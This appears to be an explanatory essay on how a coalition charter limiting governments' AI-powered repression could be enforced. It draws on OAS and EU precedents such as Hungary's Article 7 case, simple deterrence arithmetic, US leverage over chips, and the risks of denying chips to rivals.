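Under the Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001, two-thirds of the members of the Organization of American States (OAS) can suspend a country after an unconstitutional interruption of democracy. On 28 June 2009, Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The OAS suspended Honduras six days later, with no votes against. The suspension did not restore Zelaya to the presidency, and the OAS readmitted Honduras in June 2011, after Hondurans had elected someone else and Zelaya had returned from exile. The suspension may still have discouraged officers in other countries from attempting coups, but this is hard to verify because there is no record of coups that were never attempted.

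Venezuela was harder because its government weakened democracy gradually, through courts and electoral authorities, so there was no obvious time to act. The head of the OAS invoked the charter in 2016. In April 2017, Venezuela announced that it would leave the OAS, which took two years. In June 2018, 19 countries voted for a resolution that opened the way to suspension, but suspension needed 24 votes. Eleven countries abstained, including several Caribbean states that had bought Venezuelan oil on easy terms. A government that breaks a charter on AI could likewise be judged by countries that are its customers.

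The European Union has an even stricter rule. Article 7 of its founding treaty allows it to suspend a member's voting rights for seriously breaching its values, but this requires a unanimous vote of the other members, as bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* explains. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. By May 2025 ministers had held eight hearings without settling the matter, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts* (2025). Too few governments supported going further, as bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* reports. For years Hungary and Poland, which was facing its own Article 7 procedure, promised to protect each other.

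Unanimity is difficult even without such pacts. If each of 26 other members had a 95% chance of voting for suspension, independently of the rest, the chance of a unanimous vote would be only about 26%, while a two-thirds majority would be almost certain. In practice, friendly governments vote together, so an offender could block suspension with one reliable friend under a unanimity rule but would need nine under a two-thirds rule.

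Courts have reached decisions on Hungary more easily than EU governments have. In January 2026, according to eucrim (2026), the European Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by voting against the EU's common position on reclassifying cannabis. That case concerned a single vote, while EU governments had gone more than seven years without deciding the broader question of whether Hungarian democracy was at serious risk.

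### Withdrawing benefits

The EU put more pressure on Hungary by withholding money, which does not require unanimity. Some of the freezes needed a weighted majority of governments, and others only a decision by the European Commission. After Péter Magyar defeated Viktor Orbán in the April 2026 election, the EU announced that it would release more than €16 billion if Hungary's reforms stayed on track, according to The Jordan Times' *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings*. That is about 8% of Hungary's annual GDP. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, expected a final decision on the Article 7 case in early 2027.

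It is unclear how much the frozen EU money mattered. For years after the freeze began, Orbán kept most of the policies the EU objected to, and the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* describes the situation as considerably worse than when the procedure started. But Magyar campaigned on recovering the money, so the freeze gave voters another reason to want a change. Something similar happened in Poland, where the EU unblocked €137 billion after voters had removed the government in 2023. If the penalties worked, it was mainly through elections that the ruling party could still lose.

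### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a breach if the chance that other members find and punish it (p), times the value of the benefits lost (B), is greater than the gain from the breach (G):

p × B > G

If a member that breaches the charter has a 20% chance of being punished by losing benefits worth 10, it expects to lose 2, so the charter deters only breaches worth less than 2. If punishment also takes away the gain, for example because the member has to delete the data it collected, the limit rises to 2.5. This condition is related to the one for the repeated game between rivals, but simpler.

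Members will punish a breach only if someone discovers it, the evidence is good enough, and they then agree to act. In an invented example, the chances of these steps are 50%, 80% and 50%, so the chance of punishment is 20%. Raising the chance of discovery to 90%, perhaps by protecting whistleblowers, would raise the chance of punishment to 36% and deter breaches worth up to 3.6.

Delay also weakens a penalty. EU governments first froze funds under their new rule-of-law regulation in December 2022, about four years after the Article 7 case began. If a government values next year's benefits at 80% of this year's, a loss of 10 in four years counts as only about 4.1 today. With a 20% chance of punishment, the expected loss falls from 2 to about 0.8. A prime minister who expects to leave office within four years may care even less.

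A milder penalty can deter more than a harsh one if members are more willing to use it. Suppose expulsion would do an offender 10 units of harm, but there is only a 20% chance that the others would catch and expel it. Halting new chip deliveries for a year might do 4 units of harm, and the chance of that might be 70% if an independent panel could order it without a vote. The expected harm would then be 2.8 units from the halt, compared with 2 from expulsion. The EU's experience fits this pattern, since governments that never agreed to suspend Hungary's voting rights did agree to freeze some of its EU funding.

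### A small member and the United States

The next table applies the condition to two members. All the figures are invented, and the benefits are on a common scale.

| | Small member | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that others discover and prove a breach | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that they then punish it | 50% | 5% |
| Combined chance | 20% | 2% |
| Value of the benefits it would lose | 10 | 3 |
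| The charter deters breaches worth less than | 2 | 0.06 |

Suspension would hurt a small member that buys almost all its advanced chips from the others and relies on them for defence, and the others would lose little by imposing it. The United States designs most of the chips, is home to most of the leading AI companies and supplies much of its allies' intelligence and protection, so suspending it would deprive the other members of many of the coalition's benefits. Suspension would therefore hurt the United States less, and the other members would be less likely to impose it.

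The United States depends on its allies for the most advanced chips, which are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. If these suppliers acted together, they could seriously damage American AI. But they would also lose their main customers and might lose American protection. A Taiwanese government is unlikely to risk that over the use of face recognition in an American city.

For the United States, then, a charter would have to work mainly through American law. An executive order delayed the purchase of Paragon's spyware for almost 11 months without any threat from a foreign government. Amodei's domestic proposals, such as the limit on buying personal data, could also bind the government if Congress passed them, and American courts could enforce them even if the coalition never formed.

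Under its current policy, the United States is unlikely to join on Amodei's terms. It voted against non-binding UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons in 2025, and it cut Anthropic off from military contractors after the company insisted on limits much like these. The other democracies could adopt a charter without the United States, but they would have much less to offer new members or withhold from offenders.

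If the United States does join, it could also use its position as the main supplier to decide in practice which breaches matter. It might overlook surveillance by a useful ally while cutting off a government that had opposed it in a trade dispute. An independent panel that published its reasons would make this harder, but members would have to agree to the panel at the start, before they knew which governments its findings would embarrass.

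### Members that stop being democratic

Penalties fail when the gain from a breach is large enough. A government that uses AI to find and silence every organised opponent might stay in power for decades. If that is worth 50 units to its leaders and the chance of punishment is 20%, the membership benefits they stand to lose would have to be worth more than 250 units to deter them. A charter may discourage a police minister from buying an intrusive system, but it can do little to stop leaders who want to end democracy.

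Safeguards that could help against such leaders have to work before the breach. Amodei suggests that a legal panel or the courts could control an off switch for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. Either would give more people a chance to stop a leader's unlawful order. But a government that has replaced its judges would also control any switch those judges hold. A foreign body could hold the switch instead, but no democracy at war would accept that.

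It is also hard to decide when a member has stopped being a democracy. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. Since then, its authorities have jailed several opposition leaders and reportedly used face recognition to identify and fine protesters. Even if the convention were in force, parties could restrict Georgia's role in their meetings only after the Council of Europe had removed it from membership for a serious violation. A charter could set clearer triggers, such as postponing an election or ignoring a constitutional court, but governments that weaken democracy tend to have good legal advice and would try to stop just short of those triggers.

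Expulsion can also hurt the wrong people. When the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, Russians lost the right to take their government to the European Court of Human Rights over later abuses. An expelled member of a technology coalition would also keep the chips and software it had already received. Chips work for years, and nobody can recall a copied AI model. Members could limit this by offering access through data centres outside the recipient's territory, which they could switch off. But a government that wants AI for its own defence would hesitate to depend on access that others could cut off.

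### Effects on members and on outsiders

Amodei's coalition contains several policies with different effects on competition.

| Policy | Effect on members | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting AI-powered repression | Limits their conduct, if anyone enforces it | An example they can ignore |
| Sharing chips | Faster acquisition | A reason to join |
| Denying chips to adversaries | Lost sales | Slower acquisition at first, and a reason to build their own |
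| Mutual defence | More AI weapons and cyberdefence | A stronger bloc to fear |
| Common safety tests | Limits conduct and may slow the release of some models | Some may copy them |

Only the adversaries face a limit on acquisition. Members would ensure they had enough AI-powered drones, so the coalition might restrain their use of AI against their own citizens while increasing how much AI their armies buy. Amodei openly says that the aim is to put democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments, and that members must behave better at home to take part.

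Supporters can argue that a coalition like this would eventually draw other countries in. Candidates for EU membership have changed thousands of laws to gain access to the EU's market and money. Chips and protection might be just as attractive to a middle-income country with a mixed human rights record. A bloc with a large lead could also test its systems more carefully, as in the model of racing teams, and a rival that could not catch up might prefer to negotiate. China was also buying military AI well before anyone proposed the coalition, so forming it would not start a race.

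This argument is more convincing for countries in the middle than for China. Hungary had to give up some control over its courts and public contracts to get its EU money. China's leaders would have to give up surveillance that they probably consider essential to staying in power, and no amount of chips is likely to be worth that to them.

Critics of the rivalry strategy think that it would speed up the arms buildup it is meant to counter. How a government treats its citizens does not determine whether it will attack its neighbours, and a cautious autocracy could reassure a bloc that sorts countries by political system only by changing its regime. Amodei's arguments would alarm a Chinese planner. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, and then recommends keeping China behind. In the January essay, he also recommends helping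 democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that believed this would have good reason to spend more on AI, and to do so secretly.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, raises a different objection. Inspectors also need to see what outsiders are doing, because an engineered virus or an AI system out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Outsiders are unlikely to admit inspectors under rules they had no part in writing. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants a UN process on verification and a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

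Ryan is right that a club cannot inspect countries outside it. But the nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging, because nuclear inspectors count physical material and the treaty let five powers keep their weapons. Ryan also concedes that inspection is difficult in biology and cyber security, and that the United States withdrew from talks on inspecting biological weapons in 2001. A worldwide body would find it as hard to check software as any other agreement would, and it would have more members who could block it.

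Chinese officials object to rules written by a few countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and China proposed an international organisation for AI, becoming the first major power to formally do so, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The objection serves the Chinese government's interest in getting more chips and facing fewer questions about surveillance. It may still persuade countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, whose only part in Amodei's plan is to join later or receive some of the benefits. If China offered them AI without conditions, some would take it, and the world could end up with two blocs arming against each other.

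The Cold War offers a partial precedent for denying technology to rivals. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies withheld sensitive goods from the Soviet bloc through COCOM, an informal committee without a treaty. Members did not always make their companies comply. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold Soviet shipyards machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Japan tightened its law only after a whistleblower exposed the sale and Washington protested. COCOM probably helped keep Soviet computing behind, but it did not end the arms race, and the Soviet Union put great effort into stealing and copying what it could not buy.

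Denying a rival advanced chips can reduce its capability and intensify the race at the same time. Suppose a rival spends 100 on military AI, which buys 100 units of capability, and losing access to the best chips cuts what each unit of spending buys by 30%. If fear of the bloc raises its spending to 130, it ends up with 91 units. Its spending would have to rise by about 43% to cancel the effect. But if domestic factories improve until the loss is only 10%, spending 130 buys 117 units, more than the rival would have had without the bloc. So the case for denial depends heavily on whether it gains members enough time and what they do with it.

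Democracies could adopt the surveillance limits separately from any controls on chips or defence, without falling behind China or giving it a new reason to arm. They could also admit any government that met published standards of conduct, whatever its political system, so that outsiders would know what they had to change. Because such a charter would no longer control chips or defence, members would have fewer benefits to withdraw from offenders, and the charter would depend even more on each member's own courts.
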